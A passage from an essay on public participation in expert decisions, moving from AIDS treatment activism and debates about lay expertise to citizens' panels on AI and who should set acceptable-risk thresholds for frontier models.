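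In June 1994 Harrington's new organisation, the Treatment Action Group, joined three others in asking the FDA not to invite Roche to apply for accelerated approval of its next drug, saquinavir, until everyone had discussed what evidence to require. David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner, called the activists' plea extraordinary in his *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994). He remembered activists climbing the walls of the agency's building a few years earlier to demand barely tested drugs. Spencer Cox of the Treatment Action Group said "We were naive" when explaining the change in Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*.

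Many other activists were furious with the group, but companies ran larger trials. Roche doubled one of its trials from 1,500 to 3,000 patients. In 1996 an Abbott trial, using a design the group had suggested, found that the company's drug ritonavir halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. Harrington credits his group's campaign for much of this. He is not a neutral source, but doctors did get far better evidence than they had for ddC.

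The activists' support for early approval was partly justified. Some senior scientists had supported CD4 counts too, ddI did help, and patients had few alternatives in 1991. In 1994 Kessler said he heard nobody arguing that the FDA should have rejected any of the AIDS drugs it had approved. The clearer mistake was expecting companies to finish studies of drugs they could already sell. In *Don’t Weaken the F.D.A.’s Drug Approval Process*, Gonsalves, Harrington and Kessler (2015) still defended accelerated approval, but only if companies had to prove the benefit afterwards.

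### Activists who became experts

As the leading activists learned more science, they had less in common with the people they spoke for. One member of ACT UP in New York recalled meetings around 1990 at which a core group threw acronyms at each other while 20 or 30 people sat at the back, mostly silent. Epstein borrows a distinction between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists from the scholar Gilbert Elbaz. The lay experts, mostly educated white men, routinely met government officials, while women in ACT UP had to stage a sit-in to get a meeting.

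The two sides also disagreed about what the seats were for. Some of the women proposed a six-month halt to meetings with officials, and soon after, the core of the New York treatment committee left to form the Treatment Action Group. Jason Heyman, an activist from San Francisco, said a prominent activist told him to leave the room when he tried to raise alternative treatments at a meeting of the community representatives. He described such people as "a wall" between other activists and the establishment. Epstein calls this boundary work, the same thing scientists had once done to the activists.

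There may have been good reasons to keep alternative treatments off the agenda of a committee on clinical trials. But the quarrel also shows how hard it was to know what patients wanted. Harrington complained that the activists at FDA hearings tended to be unusually keen on new drugs and to have good access to care, whereas most people with HIV had much less access and many didn't want to take toxic drugs with no proven benefit. He may have been right, but patients hadn't chosen him to represent them either.

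### Were the activists really lay people?

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, argue that the activists' success isn't good evidence for letting the public judge technical questions. They start from the dilemma that the public may reject a decision made only by accredited experts, but giving everyone a say may mean that no decision is ever reached.

Collins and Evans propose judging expertise by what people know instead of which certificates they hold. People with "contributory expertise" know enough to add to the work itself, and people with "interactional expertise" know enough to discuss it properly with those who do it. After the Chernobyl disaster, for example, sheep farmers in the north of England understood their flocks and hills in ways that government scientists did not. On this view, scientists should have listened to the farmers and the AIDS activists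 because they were experts without certificates. That reason does not extend to asking a randomly chosen person whether CD4 counts predict survival. Collins and Evans acknowledge that their theory sometimes supports more public involvement and sometimes less.

That seems right about CD4 counts. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, replied in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (Jasanoff, 2003) that public participation is meant not only to supply missing knowledge but also to let citizens challenge how experts have framed a problem and hold them to account. Brian Wynne, who had done the research on the sheep farmers, similarly objected that Collins and Evans assumed everyone agreed on what the question was. In the AIDS case, trials could answer whether a drug worked, but not whether dying patients should be allowed to take it before anyone knew.

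In 1987 nobody could have said which AIDS activists would become experts, and a rule that admitted only people with proven knowledge would have kept those who did out of some of the discussions in which they learned. Collins and Evans could answer that researchers should talk to interested newcomers and give them influence as they learn. But Epstein's findings suggest that this would make the newcomers better critics but less like everyone else. Anyone who wants to know what ordinary people think about a risk needs another way to choose whom to ask.

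### How a citizens' panel works

A citizens' panel, or citizens' assembly, is a group of people chosen by lot who study a question and make recommendations. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran one for French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step:

1. **Selection.** The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who completed a survey, 177 were willing and able to attend. A weighted lottery chose 40 of them to resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.
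2. **Briefing.** Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, explained how AI works, and two members of the national parliament discussed regulation.
3. **Questions.** The next day the participants questioned Salathé and a speaker from an association called CH++.
4. **Deliberation.** Small groups discussed their hopes and worries, which the whole assembly gradually narrowed down to five issues.
5. **Recommendations.** The participants drafted proposals, voted on them, and edited the wording together on a large screen.

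Their requests included a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit companies' practices, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The centre called the results a basis for further reflection but did not report that they had changed any decision.

The lottery did not make the panel perfectly representative of the public, because only about 2.5% of the people invited were willing and able to take part. A group this small can also differ from the public by chance. If 60% of the public holds an opinion, there is about a 13% chance that half or fewer of 40 randomly chosen people will hold it. A panel is useful mainly because its members have had time to think, and a large survey is a better way to count opinions.

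The choice of speakers is a more serious concern. The centre organised the panel, helped pay for it, and supplied the main expert. The participants then proposed long-term funding for AI research, with EPFL as one of the examples, and on average left with a more favourable view of AI. The briefings may have been fair, and participants rated EPFL's neutrality very highly, but people new to a subject will find it hard to notice what a speaker has left out. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that experts can capture bodies like this unless competing experts also speak. It would have been safer to let AI developers and their critics each choose some of the speakers.

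### What the public has been able to influence

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. People voted online on each other's suggestions, and Anthropic turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The company trained an experimental model on the public version and later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting the needs of people with disabilities, to Claude's constitution.

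The process was closer to an unusually open survey than to a citizens' panel. No experts briefed the participants, which avoided the risk of a slanted briefing, but participants also couldn't question anyone or discuss the issues face to face. Anthropic chose the question and decided which results to use.

In November 2025 Stanford University organised online discussions about AI agents among a sample of people from the United States and India. The participants questioned experts in small groups, using briefing materials that academic and civil society organisations had checked. Many participants were enthusiastic about agents but wanted a human to stay involved.

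Some people want panels to have much more influence. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a 2026 event in Edinburgh recommended a standing citizens' assembly on AI for the UK, though many of the 99 attendees came from government, finance, universities and the health service. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a global assembly, independent of companies and national governments, that could slow the development of dangerous AI.

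Neither the Swiss panel nor Anthropic's exercise set a limit on the acceptable probability of a catastrophe, and companies have shown little sign of asking the public for one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk they would accept, because it found no published evidence that the company had done so. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are setting these limits themselves, without democratic deliberation. In a survey cited in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risks.

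### Can a panel decide how much risk is acceptable?

One attractive division of labour is for experts to find out what a model can do and for the public to decide how much risk is acceptable and which harms count as severe. Xiyue (2026) suggests something similar in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. Specialists would investigate technical incidents, which requires speed and sometimes secrecy. Assemblies would set out society's values, agree in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted properly. That last task would make an assembly more like a forum in Bovens's sense, because officials would have to explain their actions to it.

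The division works fairly well for severe harm, which Google DeepMind said society should define. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* points out that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford might be catastrophic elsewhere. A $1 billion loss is about 0.003% of annual output in the United States, but 10% in a country with a $10 billion economy. An economist can calculate those percentages, but has no special authority to say which country's losses should define "severe".

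It is harder to apply to acceptable risk. Suppose a panel weighs a catastrophe against a delay and sets the limit at a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. If the safety team can show that the probability is at most 1 in a million, the risk is within the limit and no further value judgement is needed. But the team might only be able to say that the probability is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Somebody then has to decide how much weight to give the top of that range, which is another value judgement, as Rudner's argument about inductive risk implies. The panel could make that judgement too, but only if the team tells it how uncertain the estimate is.

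Experts can also influence the panel's answer by how they describe a risk. A 1 in 100,000 chance each year is about the same as a 1 in 1,000 chance over a century. The second probably sounds worse to most people, so a fair briefing would give both.

Companies' own rules make the division harder still. Organisations in many industries have explicit methods for deciding how much risk they can tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that frontier AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do instead. For example, a company might require stronger safeguards for any model that could help a novice make a known weapon. This limit looks technical because testers can check whether a model has reached it. But whoever chose the limit also decided, perhaps without saying so, that the risk below it was acceptable. A panel could not tell whether it agreed with that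 decision unless somebody estimated how likely the model's ability was to lead to harm, and how great the harm would be.

The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) recommends citizens' panels mainly for questions about values, but says that nobody can completely separate these questions from technical ones.

AI also differs from the AIDS case in who bears the risk. A patient who took ddI before anyone had proved it worked was risking mostly his own life, so it made sense to give patients like him a large say. A company that releases a dangerous model endangers people who never agreed to the risk and may never use the model. Those who most want the model therefore have a weaker claim to decide for everyone than those patients had to decide for themselves, which is a good reason to choose a panel by lot instead of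 relying on volunteers or customers.

Unlike members of a four-day panel, the AIDS activists sat on committees with researchers for years. This gave them time to discover that a routine rule, such as a limit on liver test results, was also a decision about whom to exclude from a trial. A standing panel could learn to spot such choices in a company's safety rules, but its members might gradually become insiders, as the activists did. Replacing a third of them every year would help prevent that, although the organisers would have to keep briefing newcomers.
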